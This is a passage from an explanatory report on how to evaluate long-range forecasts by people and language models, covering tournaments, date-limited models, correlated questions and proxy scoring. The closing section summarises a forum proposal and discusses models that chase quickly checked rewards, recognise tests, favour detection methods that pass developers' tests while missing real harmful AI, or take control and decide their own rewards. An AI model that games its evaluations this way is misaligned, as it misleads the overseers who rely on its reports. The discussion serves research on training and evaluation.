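| AUC at 5 and 25 years, generalists | 0.93 and 0.89 | about 0.86 and 0.75 |

The nuclear specialists ranked the countries almost as well over 25 years as over five. Their Brier score worsened from 0.02 to 0.05, mostly because more countries had time to change. Only one of the 42 questions resolved Yes within five years, so forecasting the base rate every time would have scored about 0.023, and the specialists barely improved on that. Within 25 years, five resolved Yes and the base rate would have scored 0.105, about twice the specialists' score, so they improved on the base rate more at the longer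 horizon.

The specialists had no advantage on questions about borders, where forecasters scored about 0.15 at 25 years, against 0.174 for the base rate. Anyone who saw only the nuclear results would have been far too optimistic about experts' long-range forecasts in general.

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects, in which 5% to 25% of cases change over 25 years. They left out questions that were too hard, such as who would be US president in 25 years, and too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. They call this a deliberately biased sample, meant to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. The study is therefore good evidence that long-range forecasting skill can exist, but its average scores don't apply to a question about housing policy.

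Poor working conditions probably made the scores worse. People spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points. They were told to round anything below 5% down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero.

For these two subjects, accuracy at five years was a rough guide to accuracy at 25 years. The specialists were ahead on nuclear weapons at both horizons and were not ahead on borders at either. But each forecast was cumulative, so a country that tested a bomb within five years also counts as a Yes at 10 and 25 years. Part of the agreement between horizons therefore comes from scoring the same event three times.

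The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists gave lower figures than the generalists for the next 10 years (5% against 13%) and the next 25 years (11% against 18%). So far, the specialists have the better scores. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate would hardly have changed an estimate of the risk by 2097.

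### What the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has shown so far

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages. The Institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022.

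The tournament had 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Some had answers due within three years, while others asked whether humanity would survive to 2100. The Institute scored the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which left 78% of the questions open. The next large group is due to resolve in 2030.

The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of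 everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

Although the averages were equal, participants made large errors in opposite directions, underestimating progress in AI and overestimating it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that direct air capture would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. On four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

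One of those four was about the year in which an AI system would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Including it now introduces early-resolution bias in favour of people who expected fast progress. Leaving it out raises the averages to about 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts. The forecasters still look too cautious about AI, and the experts are still ahead.

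The Institute had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. But when it compared participants' scores on the 38 questions with their risk estimates for 2100, the correlations were close to zero for every risk.

This is weaker evidence against near-term scores than it may seem. The Institute correlated accuracy with long-run opinions, since nobody knows the long-run outcomes. Even if the most accurate quarter of participants turn out to be better judges of the year 2100, their median estimate of a risk could match everyone else's today, with the good and bad judges differing on individual questions. And if a no-change forecast beats most individuals on the near-term questions, those questions may not distinguish skill from luck very well. The adviser can't yet use the tournament to pick a long-range forecaster, but the 2030 answers will allow a direct comparison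 between accuracy at about three years and accuracy at about eight.

### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Evaluators can backtest current language models only at short horizons, because a backtest can't start before a model's training data end. Telling the model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't remove that knowledge. Developers train a *date-limited model* only on text from before a fixed date, which allows longer horizons. If the text ends in December 1999, an evaluator can ask the model about 2004 or even 2024 and score the forecast immediately.

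Two families of such models appear in Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), *Reading or Remembering?* ChronoGPT has a version with training data ending in each year from 1999 to 2024, and DatedGPT covers 2013 to 2024. Since answers are known up to the end of 2025, an evaluator could collect five-year forecasts from the 22 ChronoGPT versions for 1999 to 2020. The evaluator would write questions for each start date, give the matching version only documents from before that date, and score its forecasts against the outcomes and a base rate taken from earlier years.

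Arunkumar and colleagues used the models more narrowly, to find out how much modern models remember. For each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, they gave each model only the date of the quarter and asked whether the first published estimate of US economic growth for it was above or below 2% a year. A model that can't know the answer might be expected to have an AUC of 0.5, but some scored as high as 0.64. The 0.64 came from the ChronoGPT version whose training data ends in 2011, which could have read about nearly half of the quarters. It still scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it can't have read about.

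A model can do this without any insight into the economy. Strong and weak quarters come in runs, so if a model leans towards "above" for some years and "below" for others, its leanings may happen to match the runs or may match them badly. When the ChronoGPT version from the year before forecast each quarter, the AUC was 0.48, and a rule that recent conditions would persist scored 0.45. A backtest therefore needs a date-only run of the same model as its baseline, and the evaluator should credit the model only with what it gains from the question and the documents.

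Six of seven modern models beat the year-matched ChronoGPT on the same quarters after a correction for multiple comparisons, which suggests that they had memorized which years had strong growth. It is hard to know how much to adjust a modern model's score for memory, and even the direction of the adjustment can change.

In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared yearly versions of models that use past returns to forecast stock returns one month to a year ahead. They made each forecast with a version whose training data ended before the forecast date, then with versions trained on later data. Among models trained on US data, the later versions were less accurate in 18 of 20 comparisons for the US market. With training data from around the world, the later versions were slightly more accurate in the median comparison. These models were trained on numbers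 instead of news, so they can't have memorized headlines, but the results rule out discounting every contaminated backtest by a standard amount.

Writing the questions after the event also allows hindsight to influence them, as it did in some of the question sets described earlier. It is safer to use questions that people wrote at the time, or to generate questions from data series by a fixed rule. Tetlock's 1997 questions would be a good source, but the training data for even the earliest ChronoGPT version runs to December 1999, after India and Pakistan had tested their nuclear bombs, so it may include some of the answers.

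The bigger limitation is that date-limited models are weak. ChronoGPT has about 1.55 billion parameters and DatedGPT about 1.3 billion, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. Earlier cutoff dates also leave less text to train on, which limits even the largest recent effort, Talkie 1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on historical text. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested Talkie 1930 and other models on how well they represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930.

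Talkie came first when the test measured how much probability a model gave to authentic answers from the period, but commercial models did better when models had to write their own answers. The benchmark doesn't test forecasting, but most AI forecasters write out their reasoning before they give a probability, so they probably depend on the ability to write good answers, which the historical models lack.

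A date-limited backtest can therefore show how much a small model's skill fades between one-year and five-year forecasts, but not how accurate a current system will be in 2031. The adviser could compare the two models' accuracy on this year's short-horizon questions, but she would have to assume that the gap between them stays the same at five years.

### How far ahead replayable environments reach

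Some recent benchmarks store the news along with the questions, so evaluators can replay a past event one date at a time. In principle, their questions could cover any time horizon, but so far the horizons have been short.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,568 Polymarket events that began and ended between June 2025 and June 2026. Each event lasted more than a week, and models forecast it on three to ten dates. The 1,338 training events had to start and close within nine months, and the 230 evaluation events within three, so no evaluation forecast could be made more than three months before its event closed.

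Another filter could distort comparisons with the market. Ye and colleagues removed events where the market was nearly certain of the outcome that occurred. Taken literally, this rule depends on the outcome. Of 100 events that the market rightly prices at 97%, the rule would remove about 97 and keep the three where the unlikely outcome occurred, which makes the market look much less accurate than it is. The market still beat all 12 models, so the filter doesn't explain that result, but the size of the gap may be wrong.

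In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) chose questions closing within 14 days. Starting on 14 September 2026, they ran searches for 150 open questions every two days and saved the results from four search services. After the questions had resolved, they ran the same searches again with filters meant to exclude later pages. For up to 92% of the questions, depending on the service, the new results effectively revealed the answer. This can happen when, for example, a website replaces a match preview with the final score but keeps the original date.

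This is why the ministries should save the search results on the day they record their forecasts. An evaluator in 2031 could then run a new experiment on the 2026 questions, such as giving the same model twice as many documents, provided the model's training ended before October 2026. Tao and colleagues collected evidence two to seven times per question. A five-year question would need 20 collections even at one a quarter. That is feasible, but collection has to start five years before the results are useful.

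### Why 400 questions can count as four

Long-range outcomes often share causes, and this limits what any of these designs can show. Suppose a cohort has 40 questions about 2031, all on things that a recession makes more likely, such as falling rents or builders going bankrupt. There is a 20% chance of a recession. If one comes, each event has a 60% chance of happening, and if not, a 10% chance. Before anyone knows about the recession, each event has a probability of

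0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

An ideal forecaster says 20% on each of 40 questions and expects a Brier score of 0.16. But if there is a recession, about 24 of the events happen and the forecaster scores about 0.40. If there isn't, about four happen and the score is about 0.10. Adding questions brings the score closer to one of these two values rather than to 0.16.

The number of independent questions that would give the same precision is

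effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

where n is the number of questions and c is the correlation between the scores on any two of them. The recession accounts for a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.04 in the chance of a Yes, out of a total variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for each outcome, so c is 0.25.

| Questions | Effective number | Standard error if independent | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
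| 10 | 3.1 | 0.076 | 0.137 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 0.012 | 0.120 |

The effective number of independent questions can't exceed 1/c, which is four here. Treating the 400 questions as independent would give a standard error ten times too small.

Comparing two forecasters on the same questions doesn't remove the problem. If a rival says 40% on every question, the ideal forecaster can expect to win by 0.04. The ideal forecaster wins by about 0.08 if there is no recession, but the rival wins by about 0.12 if there is one. In that case, more questions only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

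Spreading the questions over separate periods helps. Eight questions in each of five five-year periods have an effective number of about 14.5, if a recession in one period doesn't change the odds of one in the next. That is nearly four times the effective number for 400 questions in a single period. A live cohort would need 25 years to cover five periods, while the ChronoGPT versions already cover 2000 to 2024. The 22 possible start years don't count as 22 separate tests, though, because five-year forecasts from 2005 and 2006 cover four of the same years.

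A long-range result can depend on few separate events, as in the Tetlock study. Its nuclear questions produced 126 outcomes over the three horizons, of which ten were a Yes. All ten came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, and Pakistan's tests followed India's within the same year. Of the nine border changes, three involved Ethiopia and five involved former Soviet or Yugoslav states. The study's significance tests treated the 126 nuclear outcomes as independent, so the specialists' advantage is less certain than the reported p-value of under 0.001 implies.

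Even many separate periods may not resemble the next one. Tetlock and colleagues calculated how the specialists' scores would have changed if history had gone differently. On the question of nuclear war, the specialists scored 0.01 and the generalists 0.06, where lower is better. If a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. In the persuasion tournament, the rule of forecasting no change did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen, and it would do badly in a more turbulent decade.

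An evaluator can partly gauge this risk by reporting the results for each period as well as the average. If a date-limited model's skill was similar from 2000 to 2019 but collapsed in the period that includes the pandemic, the average hides the result that matters most to someone worried about shocks. The housing adviser could check whether a country passed a reform as large as hers in any of the five periods. If none did, the backtest has measured only how well the model forecasts housing when the law stays much the same.

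## Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

The housing adviser can't score her forecasters' five-year forecasts until 2031. In the meantime, she could compare them with what a crowd believes later, with the forecasters' own answers to related questions, or with early signs of the outcome. If the forecaster is a language model, its developer could also reward it for predicting its own next forecast. But a forecaster can do well on any of these measures and still be wrong about 2031.

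### Using a later crowd forecast as the answer

Suppose a forecaster says in 2026 that the housing law has a 20% chance of repeal by 2031, and in 2028 a crowd of forecasters puts the chance at 35%. The crowd has seen two more years of news, so an evaluator might use its forecast as a provisional answer. Call the original forecast f and the crowd's later probability c. If c is right, the forecaster's expected Brier score is

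c × (1 − f)² + (1 − c) × f² = (f − c)² + c × (1 − c)

With f = 0.20 and c = 0.35, this is 0.0225 + 0.2275 = 0.25. The first term is the squared distance between the forecast and the crowd. The second is the uncertainty that remains in 2028. This second term is the same for every forecaster, so the evaluator can rank them by distance alone. A forecaster who said 30% is closer to the crowd and has an expected score of 0.23. One who said 50% ties with the first forecaster, because 20% and 50% are both 15 points from 35%.

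For c to be right, it has to be calibrated given everything known in 2028, including the original forecast. Of the questions on which the forecaster said 20% and the crowd later said 35%, about 35% should resolve Yes. If only 25% do, the forecaster knew something the crowd ignored, and the distance overstates the forecaster's error.

The distance also leaves out the remaining uncertainty about the outcome, so mixing it with ordinary Brier scores makes forecasters look more accurate than they are. In the first section's example, 60 resolved questions averaged 0.10 and 40 open ones would eventually average 0.20. If the forecaster is ten points from the crowd on each open question, each one gets a provisional score of 0.01 and the overall average is 0.064, less than half the true 0.14. Adding c × (1 − c) to each provisional score would correct this if the crowd is calibrated.

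In 2025, Karger and colleagues described how ForecastBench scored each market question against the crowd's forecast until it resolved, and against the outcome after that. The benchmark seems to have stopped doing this by August 2026, when Dominus matched the superforecasters' published market score using only resolved questions. Market scores from the two periods therefore aren't comparable. The superforecasters' raw score was 0.074 when it included questions scored against the crowd's forecast, and 0.083 on resolved questions alone. Scoring against the crowd's forecast leaves out the remaining uncertainty about the outcome, which would make the first score lower, but the two scores also cover different questions.

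Scoring forecasters by their distance from the crowd's forecast can rank them in the wrong order if the crowd is biased. Forecasts on by-date questions tend to be too high on Metaculus, so suppose the crowd says 35% when the true probability is 25%. Forecaster A said 20% and B said 40%. B's squared distance from the crowd is 0.0025 and A's is 0.0225, so B scores better. Measured from the true probability, the two distances are swapped, and A scores better. The ranking is wrong whenever the midpoint between the two forecasts, here 30%, lies between the crowd's probability and the true one.

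Over many questions, the crowd's errors cancel out of the comparison if they are unrelated to the differences between A's forecasts and B's. They don't cancel if B tends to make the same mistakes as the crowd, as a language model trained on text from forecasting sites might.

An evaluator can partly test a crowd on questions that have since resolved. On the 3,175 ForecastBench questions mentioned earlier, the market price's Brier score improved by 0.0076 in the ten days before forecasts were due. If the price at the end was calibrated given the price at the start, the formula implies that the average squared price change equals this improvement, or a typical move of about nine percentage points. A much larger average would mean that prices were moving partly at random, and a much smaller one would mean that they were slow to react to news. Passing this test over ten days wouldn't show that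 a crowd's forecasts in 2028 about events in 2031 are calibrated.

Copying the crowd is a bigger problem. If the crowd says 35% in 2026 and still says 35% in 2028, a forecaster who copied it has a distance of zero. Someone who correctly worked out in 2026 that the chance was 60% has a distance of 0.0625 and ranks second, although their expected Brier score is better (0.24, against about 0.30 for the copier). Paleka and colleagues criticized ForecastBench's provisional answers because a system can match them by looking up the market, without forecasting anything.

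They recommend measuring a forecaster's edge over the crowd instead. An evaluator can do this before the outcome is known by checking whether the forecaster or the earlier crowd came closer to the later crowd forecast. If the crowd moves from 35% to 50%, a forecaster who said 45% at the start has a squared distance of 0.0025, compared with 0.0225 for one who copied the crowd's 35%. This rewards people who notice something before the crowd does, but it gives no credit for anything the crowd still hasn't noticed by 2028.

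No market covers the adviser's questions, so she would need her own crowd forecast, perhaps from a new panel in 2028. The panel shouldn't see the 2026 forecasts, because if its members move towards the most famous forecaster's number, each forecaster's distance from the panel will measure influence as well as accuracy.

### Checking a forecaster's answers against each other

A forecaster who gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election must be wrong about at least one of them. If the forecaster would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a given party wins, a trader can sell the forecaster a ticket on each party for a total of $1.20. The trader pays out at most a dollar and keeps at least 20 cents.

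Fixing the contradiction also improves the Brier score. If one of the two parties will win, forecasts of 60% for each have a total Brier score of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whoever wins, and changing both to 50% lowers the total to 0.50. Any set of probabilities for yes-or-no questions that breaks the rules of probability has a consistent replacement that scores better in every possible outcome.

But the contradiction reveals only part of the error. If the true chances are 80% and 20%, a forecaster who knew them could expect a total of 0.32. Correcting the contradiction would remove only 0.02 of the gap between that and 0.52, leaving 0.18.

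In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) studied whether forecasters that contradict themselves less also forecast better. They tested eight language models, with and without written reasoning, using 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All of the questions had resolved by late August 2024. From these they built groups of logically related questions, such as a question and its opposite, and asked the models each question separately.

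They measured ten kinds of contradiction. One measure is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. This profit is about 0.01 if a forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, and they counted anything at least that high as a failure. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the profit is about 0.057. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed on 58% of the pairs of opposites from the forecasting platforms.

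The study's other measure expresses each contradiction in standard deviations, allowing for the random variation expected from a forecaster who estimates probabilities from simulations. The table gives this measure's correlation with the Brier score for some of the checks. A positive correlation means forecasters who contradicted themselves more also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What should hold | Platform questions | News questions |
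|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| And | P(A and B) fits the separate probabilities of A and B | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 100% | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Or | P(A or B) fits the separate probabilities of A and B | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten together | | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The conditional check would suit the housing adviser. If a forecaster gives the law a 50% chance of passing and says that home completions have a 60% chance of rising if it does, they should give a 30% chance that both happen. If they say 45%, their forecasts contradict each other, and the adviser can find that out without waiting for the outcome.

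Some checks may work better than others because passing them takes some knowledge of how events are related. Someone who says 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including the one on opposites. They fail the conditional check (half of 50% is 25%, not 50%), a longer version of it, and one other. Those three are among the four checks with the highest average correlations.

These correlations come from a small number of forecasters. If a dozen remained after the study excluded those that scored worse than 0.25, a correlation of 0.66 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0.14 to 0.90. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others, so part of the link between consistency and the Brier score may reflect general ability. Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with the models' error rates on college-level questions from a standard knowledge test, which correlated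 with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets. Consistency had a stronger correlation, so it probably contains some information beyond what the test measures.

The study also generated 1,000 questions that resolve by 2028, and its long-range benchmark has 3,000 checks built from 900 questions. Evaluators can run these checks now. But the evidence that consistency correlates with accuracy comes from questions that resolved within one summer, so using consistency to judge forecasts about 2028 assumes that the correlation holds at longer horizons. The selection problem now affects the estimate of that correlation instead of the forecasters' scores. Once the 2028 questions resolve, evaluators can test the assumption by comparing the earlier consistency scores with the forecasts' accuracy.

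The link between consistency and accuracy also weakens when someone deliberately makes a forecaster more consistent. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o mini that answered related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. Forecasts can also be consistent just because of how they were calculated. For ForecastBench questions about pairs of events, Karger and colleagues calculated people's forecasts by multiplying the probabilities each person gave the two events. Someone who gives a recession and a fall in rents 50% each is then assigned 25% for both. That is consistent with their separate forecasts, but if rents fall in every recession and at no other time, the right answer is 50%.

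More recent work separates consistency from accuracy more clearly. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of reconciling the answers that a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 gives to related questions. The test questions come from ForecastBench and were published between May and July 2026.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Contradictions removed |
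|---|---|---|
| Model trained to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | 83–86% |
| Nearest consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% | 100% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile them | +4.0% | 100% |

A ranking by consistency would put the untrained model ahead of the trained one, even though the untrained model's forecasts were worse than the ones it started with. The trained model's gain doesn't come from consistency alone, because its training also rewarded accuracy on resolved questions and it could read the original forecaster's reasoning. Without that reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to ask a forecaster for an explanation, but the adviser shouldn't choose a forecaster just because its forecasts don't contradict each other.

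### Early signs of a distant outcome

The adviser might learn more from events that happen before 2031 and bear on what she wants to know. The Forecasting Research Institute developed *conditional trees* to find such events. Experts start from the distant question and say what they could learn sooner that would change their minds. Each event becomes a branching point, with one forecast of the distant outcome if it happens and another if it doesn't. Further events can divide each branch.

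Suppose the distant question is whether builders will complete more homes a year in 2031 than in 2026, and the early event is a 20% rise in planning approvals by the end of 2027. The adviser gives the rise a 40% chance. She thinks completions have a 70% chance of increasing if approvals rise that much, and 30% if they don't. Her overall forecast for 2031 is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46%.

One measure of the indicator's value is how far she expects it to move that forecast. Squaring each possible change and weighting it by its probability gives

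0.4 × (0.70 − 0.46)² + 0.6 × (0.30 − 0.46)² = 0.038

If her probabilities are right, learning the answer in 2027 will improve the expected Brier score of her 2031 forecast by the same amount, from about 0.248 to 0.210. The reasoning is the same as for the later crowd, except that her own updated forecast replaces the crowd's.

A dramatic event can be a poor indicator if it is unlikely. Suppose a banking crisis by the end of 2027 would cut her forecast from 46% to 5%, but she gives it only a 2% chance. The crisis question then has a value of about 0.003, less than a tenth that of the approvals question. She would do better to spend her time on approvals, although she should still plan for the crisis.

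An indicator can also show what two people disagree about. A colleague might give the rise in approvals only a 10% chance, and give completions a 60% chance of increasing if approvals rise and about a 16% chance if they don't. The colleague's overall forecast is then 20%, 26 points below the adviser's. The gap shrinks to 10 points if approvals rise and to about 14 if they don't. Most of their disagreement is therefore about approvals, and they can settle that part in 2027.

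The answer also gives each of them a Brier score. If approvals rise, the adviser scores 0.36 and the colleague 0.81. If they don't, the colleague does better, with 0.01 against the adviser's 0.16. But these scores test only their forecasts about approvals. The adviser could be right that approvals will rise and wrong that this makes more building likely, perhaps because there aren't enough bricklayers. Nobody can check her conditional forecasts of 70% and 30% before 2031, and even then she will see the outcome for only one of them, because approvals will either have risen or not. Testing such forecasts properly requires results from many similar reforms.

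People can also change an indicator without changing the outcome it stands for. If ministers know they will be judged by approvals in 2027, they might approve thousands of homes that no builder intends to start. The adviser could reduce this risk by adding an indicator that is harder to influence, such as the number of foundations laid by 2029.

Near-term questions about a subject don't necessarily indicate its future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's persuasion tournament, for example, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on near-term questions, which gave little reason to prefer either group's view of the long run. Questions on which the two groups expected different answers would have been more useful, if the difference was connected to their disagreement about the long-run risk. Tournament designers can look for such questions by first collecting conditional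 forecasts, then keeping the most informative questions.

### Rewarding a model for predicting its next forecast

Developers who train language models to forecast have the same shortage of answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) considered waiting for events too slow, so for *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* they generated about 52,000 questions from news articles that already contained the answers. The eight-billion-parameter model they trained was competitive with much larger ones on questions from May to August 2025. Training also made its forecasts more consistent on yes-or-no questions reaching to 2028, by 44% on the measure based on a trader's profit and 19% on the one based on standard deviations. No one yet knows whether its forecasts for 2028 became more accurate.

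Training on fast-resolving questions may not teach a model to make long-range forecasts. In their later paper on pitfalls, Paleka and colleagues point out that training a model on past events can reveal the answers to later training questions. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the model then makes each forecast just after learning about the preceding events, so it practises only short-range forecasting.

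In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Arun raises a different concern. Training might produce a model that aims only at results its developers can check soon. Such a model could be capable of a good five-year forecast but give whatever answer looks good now. Arun's proposal, *recursive forecasting*, replaces the distant question with a chain of short ones. At each step the model predicts what it will say at the next step, and only the last forecast is compared with the outcome. For an election in November, the chain might look like this:

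| Forecast made in | Probability | Compared with | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 40% | September's forecast of 55% | 0.0225 |
| September | 55% | October's forecast of 80% | 0.0625 |
| October | 80% | The result, Yes | 0.04 |

The August forecast is scored in September against the forecast made then. This works in principle because a calibrated forecaster's best prediction of their next forecast is their current one. If the model in August gives equal probability to a September forecast of 55% or 25%, its August forecast should be 40%. If it is certain that the September forecast will be 55%, its August forecast should already be 55%.

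The method closely resembles *temporal-difference learning*, a standard technique for training a system to estimate how well a task will turn out before the task ends. When no reward arrives before the end and later rewards count in full, the technique adjusts each estimate by

new estimate = old estimate + α × (next estimate − old estimate)

where α controls the speed of learning. The last estimate moves towards the actual result. With α at 0.1, the three forecasts in the table would become 41.5%, 57.5% and 82%. In the simplest version, the election result affects only the October estimate at first. September's estimate benefits at the next similar election, when it moves towards an improved October estimate, and August's at the one after that. A chain of five yearly forecasts could therefore need several completed five-year chains before what happened in the end influences the first forecast,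 though a model that applies lessons from one step to another might learn faster.

Arun sees the proposal mainly as a way to get good answers from a model that can already forecast. The developers would explain the rules to the model, including why honest forecasting is its best strategy, and the method might then work even before any training. Arun argues from incentives and reports no experiment. The method also requires the model to believe that the developers really will score it, which may be difficult if the model has learned to recognise tests.

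A small bias can build up along the chain. Arun's example is a model that gets its reward for accuracy but also leans towards optimistic answers. Let m be the forecast it expects to make next, and suppose it chooses its current forecast p to maximise

−(p − m)² + k × p

The best choice is p = m + k/2. If k is 0.06, each forecast is three percentage points higher than the model's expected next forecast. In a chain of five yearly forecasts, the last is then three points too high, the fourth is six and the first is fifteen. With 60 monthly steps over the same five years, the bias would push the first forecast to 100% from almost any starting point. Shorter steps bring quicker feedback but give this kind of bias more chances to accumulate. Arun notes that under a logarithmic score the bias would grow exponentially rather than by a constant amount at each step.

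Other errors enter only once. If the model has little information about elections, its October forecast will be uncertain, and its August forecast can account for that. Training should also reduce the accumulating bias, because the error at each step is visible. When the model forecasts 53% and its next forecast averages 50%, the difference lowers its reward.

Until the outcome is known, training can't detect a bias that stays the same along the chain. If every forecast is 15 points too high, each one matches the next, and the error appears only in the final comparison. A model that always forecasts 50% gets a perfect score at every step before the last. In the adviser's case, scores from 2027 to 2030 would show whether the forecasts kept changing in predictable ways, but she would have to wait until 2031 to learn whether they had been right.

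All the rewards therefore depend on a trustworthy final answer. If the ministry starts counting converted offices as new homes in 2030, a model that predicted the change would have forecast the new count at every step in the chain. In a similar example from Arun about AI safety, a model forecasts which method of detecting harmful AI systems will work best, and the developers settle the question by testing the methods on systems they have deliberately made harmful. The model then has an incentive to recommend a method that does well in this test, even if it would miss a real case. If the question is whether AI systems will take control from people, systems that had taken control might also decide the reward. Arun therefore suggests using this way of scoring mainly for events that will resolve well before such a takeover could happen.

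The forecasts can also influence the outcome. If voters see a published forecast and abandon a candidate who seems certain to lose, the model is rewarded for predicting a loss it helped cause. This can happen with any public forecast, but in a chain of forecasts it can happen at every step.

One reader of the post suggested avoiding chains by training a date-limited model to forecast events up to the present. If the model's text ended in 2022, its forecasts could be scored immediately against real outcomes up to about four years ahead, without relying on its later forecasts. The reader wasn't sure this would help with a model that aims only at quickly checked results. The longest forecasts would also be a year shorter than the adviser's five-year questions require.
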